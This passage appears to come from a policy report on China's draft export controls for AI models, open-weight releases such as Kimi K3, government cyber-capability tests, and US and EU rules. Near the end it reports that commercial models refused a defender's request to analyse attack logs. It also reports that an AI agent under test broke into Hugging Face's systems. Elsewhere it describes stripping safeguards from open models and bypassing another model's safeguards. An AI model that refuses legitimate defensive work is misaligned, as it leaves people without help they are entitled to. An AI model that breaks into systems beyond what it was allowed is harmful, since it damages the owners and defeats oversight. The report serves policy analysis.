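The ranking test is the vaguest. It refers to public evaluations by "mainstream" Chinese and foreign testing organisations and by large industrial platforms. The ranking could concern overall performance, a specialised ability, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency or something else. The ministries don't name the rankings that count, and existing ones often disagree. If usage rankings count, a cheap, mediocre model could qualify because many people use it.

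The table applies the tests to Kimi K3 and to an invented model with 1.9 trillion parameters, trained with 2 × 10^25 operations.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10^26 operations | Not met, on current estimates | Not met: a fifth of the threshold |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Met: 2.8 trillion | Not met: 5 per cent too small |
| World top ten at the time of export | Makes no difference, since one test is enough | Depends on the ranking and the date |
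| Result under the draft | Restricted | Restricted only if it ranks in a top ten |

Suppose the invented model ranks ninth on a respected coding test in March. Its developer would need a licence to send the weights to a customer in Dubai. If two better models appeared by June, the model would drop to eleventh, and the developer could send the same weights without a licence, unless the model was in another top ten. A model could also drop out of 4E091 as rivals improved, but only when someone published a better open model, whereas under the Chinese draft a new closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic could have the same effect.

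The "restricted" label would limit Kimi K3 less than it seems to, because Moonshot AI has already published the weights for anyone to download and the draft excludes technology that is already public. But Moonshot would still need a licence to sell a foreign company the technology it has kept private, such as unpublished training methods.

### Training data and tools for cyberattack

Two other entries cover models of any size, based on the data used to train them. Chinese law gives special protection to "important data", which the country's internet regulator defines broadly as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. "Core data" is a more sensitive category. The ministries would prohibit the export of models trained on core data and offered as a service, and require a licence for those trained on important data.

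Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that this rule can apply even if the data never leaves China. For example, a company might train a small model on confidential records of the national power grid and then sell the weights to a foreign engineering firm. The seller could need a licence even though the firm receives no records, presumably because a model can retain some information from its training data.

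The important-data entry has two exceptions. One is for data that anyone can lawfully obtain from public sources. The other has four conditions: important data made up no more than 0.1 per cent of the data the developer used, it did not substantially improve research on core technologies in the field concerned, the developer took the necessary security measures, and the model does not reproduce the important data in its answers. If officials measure the share in tokens, a 20-trillion-token training set could include up to 20 billion tokens of important data under the second exception. A model that qualifies for either exception could still need a licence under the three tests for large models.

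The Straits Times, which carried a Bloomberg report, describes the data rule and the 2-trillion-parameter rule as a single test, so the control would cover only models that meet both. That would make it much narrower than if the rules were separate entries, which is how Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal both read them.

The ministries distinguish between hacking tools used for attack and those that also help defenders. They would prohibit exports of AI technology that writes malicious code and keeps changing it to avoid detection, if it meets certain performance thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Exporting AI that helps people find security flaws would only require a licence. A bank can use such a tool to repair its own software, so a complete ban would be hard to justify.

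It is less clear how the rules would treat a general-purpose model that can do both, such as Anthropic's Mythos. Chinese companies are trying to build their own versions, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report. If officials decided that one of these models met the thresholds for malicious code, the company could not lawfully export it, and the special treatment for open-source releases would not apply. Such a decision would be strong evidence for the no-download version of the claim. If officials treated the model as an ordinary large model, the company could probably still publish it.

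Some of the other AI entries have little to do with frontier models. They cover chip design, computing clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, voice recognition, the detection of faked images and recordings, and translation of China's minority languages. The ministries would also prohibit exports of high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government systems.

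### What companies could still do

The effect of the draft on a foreign customer would depend on how the model reached them. MOFCOM explained its approach in questions and answers reprinted in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The main question is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to somewhere outside. Suppose a bank in São Paulo wants to use a restricted Chinese model:

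- If the bank uses the model through an API, a website or an app, the developer needs no export licence.
- If the developer puts the model on its own servers in Brazil and serves the bank from there, the weights have left China. The developer needs a licence but may get it automatically, because MOFCOM considers the risk relatively controllable.
- If the developer gives the bank the weights to run on the bank's own servers, it needs an ordinary licence, which officials can refuse.
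- If the developer publishes the weights for everyone, it needs a licence for the first release but can get that automatically.
- If the developer supplies a "lightweight" version that runs on the bank's phones and laptops, the control does not apply. MOFCOM has not defined "lightweight".

The American order in June restricted online access, but China's draft does not. The draft is closer to 4E091 and is odd in a similar way, in that the developer could more easily release the model to the whole world than provide it to one bank.

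But the draft restricts publication more than 4E091, which did not cover published weights at all. The Chinese exclusion covers only technology that is already public. National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) explains that a first release does not qualify, so the developer would have to use the automatic licence. MOFCOM's phrase for this procedure means roughly "filed and exported at once".

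The rule's effect depends on whether officials could refuse an "automatic" licence, and the ministries have not published the procedure. If officials had to grant one to every applicant, the licence would be little more than a notification, like the email that American programmers had to send when they published encryption code after 2000. If they could refuse one for a model that worried them, China could stop an open release before it happened, a power the United States lacks. Chinese officials could already stop a company informally, but a licensing rule would give them a regular opportunity to do so.

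The draft therefore weakens the no-download version of the claim but strengthens the reserved-power version. If the final rules keep the automatic licence, Beijing will have a stated policy of letting people download models it has listed as sensitive. That would come close to the settled decision that could refute the no-download version, though nobody would know whether the policy could survive a serious incident.

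MOFCOM also promises easier exports for some projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China proposed in 2025. So some countries would probably have better access than others to technology that still needs a licence. But the draft does not distinguish between countries, or between foreigners and Chinese citizens, for online use of restricted models.

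### The registration duty

Although the draft list is still only a proposal, companies must already register exports of the technologies on it. The duty applies when a company transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. MOFCOM can add other cases. Companies must also register exports they had started but not finished by 16 October.

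Registration requires a filing but no approval, and each company must decide for itself whether its technology is on the list. According to ChinaTalk, companies must state on the form who will receive the technology, what they will use it for and how secret it is. The form also covers exports made without a contract, possibly to capture open-source releases, since a developer that posts weights online signs no contract with the people who download them.

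Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax, two well-known developers of open models, had completed the registration process for publishing models and authorising their use abroad, the state-linked account reported on 22 October. MiniMax confirmed this for some of its recent and forthcoming models, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*.

The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) describes the companies as having filed a form rather than passed a review, despite its headline. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) adds that the state-media account did not identify the model versions or the destination countries. The quick registrations show that the temporary system had not stopped these two companies from releasing models, but they are little evidence of how officials would treat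 a more dangerous model.

These two companies' early registration is also odd, because neither had a model on ChinaTalk's list of those above 2 trillion parameters. They may have registered because one of their models was in a top-ten ranking, because they were developing a larger one, or to be safe. When the tests are this vague and registration is easy, a cautious company will probably register even if it doesn't have to. MOFCOM would then learn about many models that the final list may not cover.

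The temporary duty already slightly supports the no-conditions version of the claim. A Chinese company must now tell the government before licensing a listed model abroad, which is a light condition on the model itself.

### Why Beijing wants the controls

MOFCOM gives security as its main reason for the controls. It says terrorists, criminals or other hostile groups could use some of these technologies to attack critical infrastructure, defence systems or government networks, and that restricting exports will help keep AI under human control. This rationale explains the entries on malicious code and sensitive data well, but it is less convincing for the large-model entry, because a criminal could still use a restricted model through an API. A model could also qualify because it ranks highly for safety or efficient training, neither of which makes it dangerous.

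The exemption for online access can still make sense on security grounds, because a company that runs the model itself can watch for abuse and cut off a user. But publishing weights removes that control completely, so this reasoning does not explain why publication should qualify for an automatic licence when a private delivery to one bank does not.

Protecting intellectual property explains more of the large-model entry. The ministries list source code, network design and training methods alongside weights. Foreign rivals could learn to build such a model more cheaply from unpublished code and methods, which are more valuable to them than the finished product. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese analysts who also speak of preventing an outflow of core technologies. The Manus case fits this reading,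 since Meta would have acquired the company's engineers and methods along with its product.

These motives overlap in official thinking. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping said that protecting intellectual property bears on national security, so a Chinese official might see no need to choose between the two motives.

Other observers see the list as a bargaining tool. In recent years Beijing has mostly added technologies that other countries find hard to replace, such as methods for processing rare earths and making battery materials. A commentary in a Hong Kong outlet, HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), argues that China now has leverage of its own against American controls on chips. China has used controls on materials in this way, pausing them for short periods so that it can still threaten to resume them. In November it extended a pause in its controls on exports of gallium,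 germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026).

AI models would give Beijing much weaker leverage than minerals do. A factory that runs out of gallium may have to stop work, but a company that loses access to the next Chinese model can keep using the last one it downloaded or pay for an American one. The threat would be more serious for businesses and governments that rely on free Chinese models because they can't afford or don't trust American ones. They would fall behind gradually as newer models came out that they could not download.

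Finally, the government may be collecting information before it decides. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue in which the ministries required registration while a list was still a draft, and thinks officials want better data for deciding what to license. MOFCOM largely confirms this, saying that registration is meant to show it the demand for exporting these technologies, as well as to prevent risks.

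Information-gathering thus explains the registration duty well, but not why the ministries chose these 40 technologies. For frontier models, the draft looks mainly like an attempt to keep know-how in China without giving up the foreign users that open releases attract. The cyberattack entries have a more direct security purpose and fit the claim better, because they would forbid some exports on the ground that the technology is dangerous.

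### Still a draft in December

The public comment period closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final list by early December. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a commentary published after the deadline, still calls the additions "proposed". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), a client briefing of 3 December, does too.

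Earlier revisions took months to go from draft to adoption. The ministries published a draft on rare-earth magnets and other technologies in December 2022 and adopted it almost a year later. The next one, on battery materials, took about six and a half months, from January to July 2025, according to CISTEC's *中国における EV 用電池正極材料等の製造技術等の輸出規制について* (2025). If the AI list takes as long as these did, it would become law between late April and early October 2027. Officials could move faster, since AI models change more quickly than magnets or batteries.

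The draft could still change. China's Ministry of Commerce has asked for comments on the thresholds and exemptions, and says it will remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. A fixed threshold of 2 trillion parameters may soon cover ordinary models as well as the best ones. DeepSeek and Z.ai already have models near or above 1 trillion parameters, and ChinaTalk expects their next releases to exceed the threshold.

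The delay gives these companies a reason to release model weights early. If a developer publishes the weights of a 3-trillion-parameter model before the final list takes effect, it will have to register the release but won't need a licence. Under the current draft, those weights would count as public technology, and the new controls would never apply to them.

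## Powerful models that anyone can download

On 4 November 2026, 19 days after China proposed export controls on AI models, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro for anyone to download. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the proposal would require a licence for models with 2 trillion or more. Chinese developers had been publishing strong models all year without their government stopping them. These releases are the best evidence against the prediction, especially the version in which no government will allow free download. The strength of this evidence depends on how close the models are to the frontier, and on whether Beijing would also allow the release of a model that led the world.

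### The Chinese open models of 2026

DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 series in April, with a larger V4-Pro and a smaller V4-Flash, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek-V5 占位符现身 Harness 代码库，为新一代大模型提前铺路* (2026). By June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the most capable open model at hacking. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that the company described K3 as the first open model in the 3-trillion-parameter class.

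K3's licence is a modified version of the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and share software almost freely. Under the main modification, a business that sells access to models, and whose group earns more than $20 million in any 12 months, must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially (Willison, 2026), presumably so that Moonshot gets a share of the income. The clause does not stop a foreign army or a criminal from downloading the model.

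Few people can run K3 themselves, because Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips working together (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). Most users therefore rent it from a company that has the chips. Willison counted seven such companies on the marketplace OpenRouter on the day the weights came out.

Price is a large part of the appeal. GLM-5.2 costs $4.40 per million tokens of output, compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*, a news digest. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase told the press the company had halved its AI spending after moving to Kimi and GLM models. The magazine also reports that the delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi for some of its simpler tasks.

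The developers have their own reasons to publish. American export controls limit how many advanced chips they can buy, so they struggle to serve every customer themselves. An analyst quoted in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* argues that such a company can still gain influence if other firms run its model. Moonshot also still sells subscriptions and API access to K3.

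Beijing has both tolerated and encouraged openness. Its 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan called for cross-border open-source communities. According to Commey, the chair's statement from China's World AI Conference in July 2026 endorsed "responsible" international open-source ecosystems. The word "responsible" leaves room for exceptions, but a government that planned to stop its companies from releasing open models soon would have had little reason to endorse such ecosystems.

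### What British and American testers found in Kimi K3

When Moonshot announced K3, Fortune (2026) wrote that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested K3 together and soon found that it was much weaker at hacking than such comparisons implied. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the weights came out.

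One of their two tests, ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets towards a complete attack using each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The most capable closed models reached it for about 20 of the flaws, while K3 reached it for none.

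The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company's network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, begins after the intruder has got in, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven.

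UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones because it had no active defenders, no penalty for easily detected attacks, and a working attack path built in by its designers. The overall estimate of K3's ability is based only on ExploitBench, so it is less certain than the estimates for other models.

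The testers switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. This is a sensible way to test ability, but it exaggerates K3's disadvantage for a criminal, who would have to get past the safeguards on a public American model. K3's own safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations. Cost matters too. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long run on a simulated network would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about seventy attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus.

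Beijing therefore had a public warning from two foreign governments before the weights went online, and let the release go ahead. But the warning was fairly mild, since the same assessment put K3 well behind the best models.

### How far behind they are

In July, AISI published its first comparison of how well open and closed models hack. It concluded that the gap had shrunk during the year, Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465*. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, while in the first nine months of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, estimated in the autumn that open models were two to five months behind in general. Epoch AI's average of about four months is within that range.

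These averages combine tasks with very different results. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reproduces Moonshot's results for K3.1 Pro. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, the model scored 65.7 per cent, slightly below Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4) and above GPT-6 Astra (58.2). On a version of the test with scientific tasks, it scored 38.1, far below Astra's 68.1. The company Arena ranked it first among open models and thirteenth overall, based on more than 17,500 real working sessions.

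K3.1 Pro is thus a frontier model for some kinds of programming, but not for science. It would not count as a frontier model at all only if the term were limited to the best two or three models in the world. That definition would make the prediction safer but much less interesting, because governments could allow unrestricted use and export of any model a few months old without proving it wrong.

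Officials who worry about attacks also have to consider what a model can do, regardless of its rank. In April 2026 Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous to offer to the public. If open models are four to seven months behind, they should reach that level between August and November 2026. The July tests suggest that K3 had not reached it. K3.1 Pro may be close. Moonshot reports that it scored 74.7 on ExploitBench, against 83.0 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 100 for GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot may have run the test differently from the two governments, so the size of the jump from K3's 32 per cent is unreliable.

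### Why a release is permanent

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot delete their copies. It can take down its own page, and a government can order websites and hosting companies in its territory to remove the files, but anyone who kept them can share them again. The developer also cannot correct mistakes in those copies. When Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier and applied it to every user. If someone finds a similar problem in K3, Moonshot can publish a better version, but nobody has to switch to it.

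Users can also remove the safeguards that come with an open model. According to Gomes, AISI found that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes were enough. Refusals are easy to undo because training a model to refuse leaves the dangerous information in it. Leaving that information out of the training data is more durable, although someone with the data, chips and expertise could still train the model on it later.

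A published model becomes less dangerous in one way as it ages, because defenders fix the software flaws it can find and can use newer models to look for more. But many organisations are slow to install the fixes, so an old model can stay useful to attackers for years.

Developers can also copy some of a closed model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. This takes far less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch. Anthropic (2026) says distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, but cannot make them equal or better.

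The White House accused Moonshot of training K3 on the answers of an Anthropic model, a practice known as distillation. China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but also argued that the practice was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might explain why K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other tasks. This is plausible because closed models often refuse to answer questions about hacking, so a company copying one would collect few good answers. But K3 was also weak at mathematics, which no safeguard blocks, so Moonshot may instead have trained it less on both subjects.

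Distillation and open release make each other harder to control. A company that runs a closed model can look for accounts that send suspicious numbers of prompts and shut them down. If the weights are public, a developer can run the model privately and collect as many answers as it likes. An ability that first appears in a closed American model can therefore pass into an open Chinese one and from there to developers anywhere.

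### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the draft controls

K3.1 Pro is the most direct test of Chinese policy so far, because Moonshot published it after officials proposed treating models of this size as sensitive. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that the weights are on Hugging Face and adds that Huawei has made the model work on its own chips. Foreign users may therefore not need American hardware to run it.

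The release did not surprise officials. Moonshot put the model online on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. China Daily, the state's main English-language newspaper, covered the launch on 27 October in *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). The government had 12 days to object and apparently did not.

It is unclear whether Moonshot had to register the release with the Ministry of Commerce. Jincheng Tongda & Neal say companies must already register when they license model weights for use abroad, and warn that the easier treatment promised for open source is not in force yet. Inc. Russia wrote before the weights came out that nobody knew whether the new regime would cover them. Either Moonshot registered and officials knowingly let the release proceed, or it did not register and they have tolerated that.

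The case is weaker evidence than it may seem. The licence requirement is still a proposal, so officials have not had to approve or refuse a release under it, and companies have a reason to publish before the rules are final. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Anyone could already download K3, so the new release gave away less than a completely new model would have.

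Moonshot also made the model worse at hacking by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent, compared with 90.5 for a similar version without this precaution. K3.1 Pro was still better at hacking than K3.

Other Chinese companies have become more careful too. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model and that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. It links the changes to the government's proposal to ban exports of AI tools for attacking critical systems. The companies had other reasons for caution. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers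 had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, and Alibaba may have kept its weights because it wants to sell access to them. But if the proposal did cause some of this caution, Beijing is already influencing what companies publish without having refused anyone permission.

The threshold of 2 trillion parameters is a poor guide to which open models are dangerous. On the same Moonshot hacking test, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 85.7 per cent, more than K3.1 Pro. Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever* gives its size as 552 billion parameters, about a quarter of the threshold. China would therefore require a licence for K3.1 Pro but not for V4.1 Flash, unless V4.1 Flash meets another of the draft's criteria.

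### Whether permission depends on being behind

A country that is behind in AI can win users by letting its companies publish their models, and it gives away few abilities that rivals do not already have. Both advantages would shrink if China took the lead. Its companies could then charge high prices for access, and each release would give foreign armies and intelligence services new abilities.

Moonshot has already adopted a rule of this kind. The company says it aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". As long as closed American models are far ahead at hacking, Moonshot can follow this rule and still publish nearly everything it makes. If the American companies stopped improving or Moonshot overtook them, Moonshot would have to start holding models back.

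The government's draft, by contrast, would grant automatic licences for open-source releases, including those of models that rank in the world's top ten, which are covered by one of its three tests. Officials have therefore considered the open release of world-leading models and proposed to let it continue. They could still change the final rules, or refuse a licence if a particular model frightened them. Thorbecke argues in the column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is leaving the supply of open models alone for now while making clear that it could cut it off.

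DeepSeek's next release may soon provide a better test. In October a developer noticed names such as "deepseek-v5-open" in DeepSeek's public code, though the company had not announced a V5 model by 28 October. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the next release will probably exceed 2 trillion parameters. If DeepSeek publishes it after the final list takes effect, officials will have to decide whether to grant a licence.

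The United States is not a clear example of a leading AI country that permits open release, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the weights of their best models for their own commercial and safety reasons. The US government has never had to decide whether to stop an American company from publishing the world's most capable model.

### American policy on open weights

American policy has mostly favoured open models, provided they are American. In 2024 the NTIA advised against restricting open weights for the time being, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further by supporting them. As of late 2026, the export rules still exclude published weights, and the review framework for frontier models exempts them.

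American companies have used this freedom. On 20 October Meta published Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters. Letem světem Applem's *Meta představila Muse Spark Open* (2026) calls it the most powerful American open-weight model. Two high-end Apple desktop computers with enough memory can run it. Amazon has since published Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters. Ergo scored 74.2 per cent on one programming test, against 77.9 for K3.1 Pro, according to HeadTopics' *Amazon、1.1兆パラメータのオープンウェイトモデル「Ergo」公開*. Both producer states therefore let companies give away models that are not far behind the best.

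Chinese models are more controversial. After K3 appeared, some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter defending open models. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with much of the letter but disputed the claim that open weights necessarily make security easier.

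Some people had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open weights to protect its business, which Anthropic denied in a July 2026 statement. The company argued that a ban would not stop attackers, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. It also thought that the most dangerous Chinese model might be one trained in secret for the army, which a ban would not affect. Anthropic instead asked for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

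The first two proposals would also slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the company is hardly a neutral adviser. The third could restrict open models even without a ban. A developer can fix a closed model if it fails a test after release, but an open model has to pass before release, so a strict enough test might keep the most capable open models from being released. Anthropic concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require China's agreement.

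A ban on Chinese weights could also face legal problems. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that it is unclear whether courts would let the government stop people from simply downloading and running a model. The blog Interconnected explains that K3's licence may have made the government's task easier, because large hosting companies now need a contract with Moonshot, and officials have more experience blocking business with a Chinese company than blocking a download.

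No general ban appears to be in force as of early December. Congress has been looking into the use of Chinese models at Airbnb and at Cursor, which makes programming tools, but American firms can still download them. K3.1 Pro is probably the kind of open model that Interconnects AI expected governments to ban or delay by early 2027, so its release makes that forecast look wrong, or at least early.

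### Who gains time when a model stays closed

So far the two governments have allowed open releases, but this may have been unwise. The usual argument for keeping a model closed is that it gives defenders more time. Commey formalizes this argument mathematically and asks who actually has to wait.

Suppose a developer keeps a model closed. Skilled attackers, such as intelligence agencies and organised criminals, will look for a substitute by stealing weights, distilling the model or using a foreign one. Defenders without special access will look for one too. Commey gives each group a rate, λ, at which it finds a substitute, so that the average wait is 1/λ years. The chance that a group is still waiting after t years is e^(−λt). If the model is worth q to the group, then publishing it now raises the group's expected ability at time t by

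q × e^(−λt).

The paper's baseline assumes that skilled attackers find substitutes for the AI model at a rate of 0.95 a year (an average wait of about 1.05 years) and defenders at 0.70 (about 1.43 years). The AI model is worth 1.10 to attackers and 0.95 to defenders. After one year, attackers have about a 39 per cent chance of still lacking a substitute, so publication adds 1.10 × 0.39, or roughly 0.43, to their ability. Defenders have about a 50 per cent chance, so publication adds about 0.47 to theirs. Defenders gain slightly more, even though the AI model is more useful to attackers, because defenders would otherwise have waited longer for a substitute.

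The margin of about 0.05 is very small, and it leaves out casual attackers, who would hardly ever find a substitute by themselves and so gain nearly the full value of a published model. The full calculation adds up the following for each year, with later years counting for less:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) (b − H) dt − I.

Here W is overall welfare, b is the ordinary benefit of access, and H is the harm from skilled and casual attackers that defenders don't prevent. The discount rate is ρ, and I is a one-time deduction for irreversible losses, such as losing the ability to recall the weights.

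Commey compares four policies. On the baseline numbers, the best policy is to give selected defenders the model first and publish it later (−1.07), closely followed by publishing it at once with safeguards (−1.11). Keeping it closed scores −1.46, and publishing it with minimal restrictions scores −1.96. The best head start for defenders was 1.72 years, but the exact length means little because it is close to the calculation's two-year limit.

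A head start helps only if defenders put protections in place before attackers find a substitute. If defenders take an average of 0.4 years to do this, as in the baseline, their chance of finishing in time is about 18 per cent with a head start of 30 days and 70 per cent with one of a year. If these numbers are roughly right, the short early-access periods that American companies offered in 2026 would have been long enough for only the quickest defenders.

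All the numbers are assumptions, and the ranking depends heavily on them. Across 2,048 combinations of values, publishing with safeguards was best in 44 per cent and keeping the AI model closed in 18 per cent. When Commey allowed a wider range of values, the two policies were almost equal, at 33 and 32 per cent. These percentages are not probabilities, because nobody knows which values are realistic. Commey's model is mainly useful for showing what people need to measure before they claim that secrecy delays attackers. Most of this, including how long skilled attackers really wait, has not been measured.

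Gomes argues against restriction on different grounds, saying that it moves risk to places where it is harder to see. People who cannot get a model legally may turn to unofficial copies, smuggled chips or providers in countries with weaker rules. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that their staff were using forbidden AI tools. Both show that people evade restrictions, but neither measures what happens when a government restricts open weights. The use of open models is already hard to see, since people can run them on their own machines without any provider watching. Large models such as K3 are a partial exception, because most people have to rent them from a hosting company that could keep records and refuse customers. Restricting open models would hide more activity only if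 many users moved from monitored services to hidden ones.

A case from July 2026 shows why defenders sometimes need a model they can run themselves. An AI agent that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 records of the intruder's actions. It first tried commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. It finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the evidence private. Commey notes that this does not prove open release is better overall, since an emergency service for verified defenders might have worked as well. The provider of such a service would have to know its customers and respond within hours. Like Hugging Face, an attacker could use GLM-5.2 without anyone's permission.

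## Governments without a leading AI developer

The American and Chinese governments have both let companies publish strong models but kept ways to intervene. Another government might promise fewer restrictions. France is the obvious candidate, because the French company Mistral makes the best model from outside the United States and China. But France cannot set all the rules itself, because the European Union also regulates AI models and exports. Britain, India and the United Arab Emirates also have policies on open or national models.

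### Open models under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and it applies to foreign models offered in the EU as well as to European ones. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's text of the Act, gives the developers of general-purpose models four main duties:

- keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and show it to regulators on request;
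- give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand it;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

A developer is exempt from the duties to document the model and inform businesses if it publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence, with information on the model's design and use. The licence must let people use, change and share the model. Kimi K3's licence might not qualify, because large businesses that sell access to models need a separate agreement with Moonshot AI.

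The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to a compliance guide. This threshold is a tenth of the one in 4E091 and in China's draft controls, and the largest known Chinese training runs exceed it. Developers of these models must test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce any systemic risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

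The Act requires less documentation for open models because outsiders can examine them directly. But *Recital 104*, an explanatory passage, states that an open licence is not enough to excuse a model that presents a systemic risk. Being able to inspect a dangerous model does not stop anyone from using it. The copyright and data duties apply to every open model because publishing weights reveals little about the training data.

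Developers would probably find it harder to keep reducing a model's risks once people have downloaded it. The EU's voluntary code of practice allows for this by encouraging developers of open models to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to users, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). The paper adds that Mistral had reportedly committed to the code.

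Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The AI Office can first negotiate with the developer, and the Commission can make any resulting promises binding. A recall would not reach copies of an open model that people had already downloaded.

European law lets companies publish the weights of very capable models, which counts against the claim that no government will allow such models to be downloaded. But it also requires companies to test any model above a fairly low threshold and reduce its risks. These conditions apply to the model itself, so the EU is not an exception to the claim that no government will allow such models without conditions.

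### What EU export law could reach

Exports fall under a separate European Union regulation on dual-use items, which defines an export to include making software "available in an electronic form" to people outside the EU. A French company that posted model weights on a public website would seem to meet this definition.

Items on the EU's control list need export authorisation. A general-purpose model is unlikely to be listed, because such lists are poorly suited to these models. SIPRI notes that software in the public domain is generally exempt anyway. Adding new items can take a long time, because the EU bases its list on agreements among exporting states, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) says that Russia, which belongs to several of these arrangements, is reportedly hampering new controls.

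Officials can also use a catch-all clause to control an item that is not on the list. Suppose a French company wants to sell a private copy of its model to a foreign laboratory. If French officials inform the company that the laboratory may use the model to develop chemical weapons, the company needs a licence to sell it. If the company already knows this, it must tell the officials, who decide whether to require a licence. Member states may also require a licence when the exporter only has grounds to suspect such a use, according to a notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026).

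The clause also covers military use in countries under an arms embargo. It works better for a sale to a known buyer than for a public release, because a company that publishes weights has no particular customer for officials to warn it about. A separate clause on surveillance covers only items specially designed to monitor people covertly. It might apply to a tool for tracking dissidents built from an open model, but not to the model itself.

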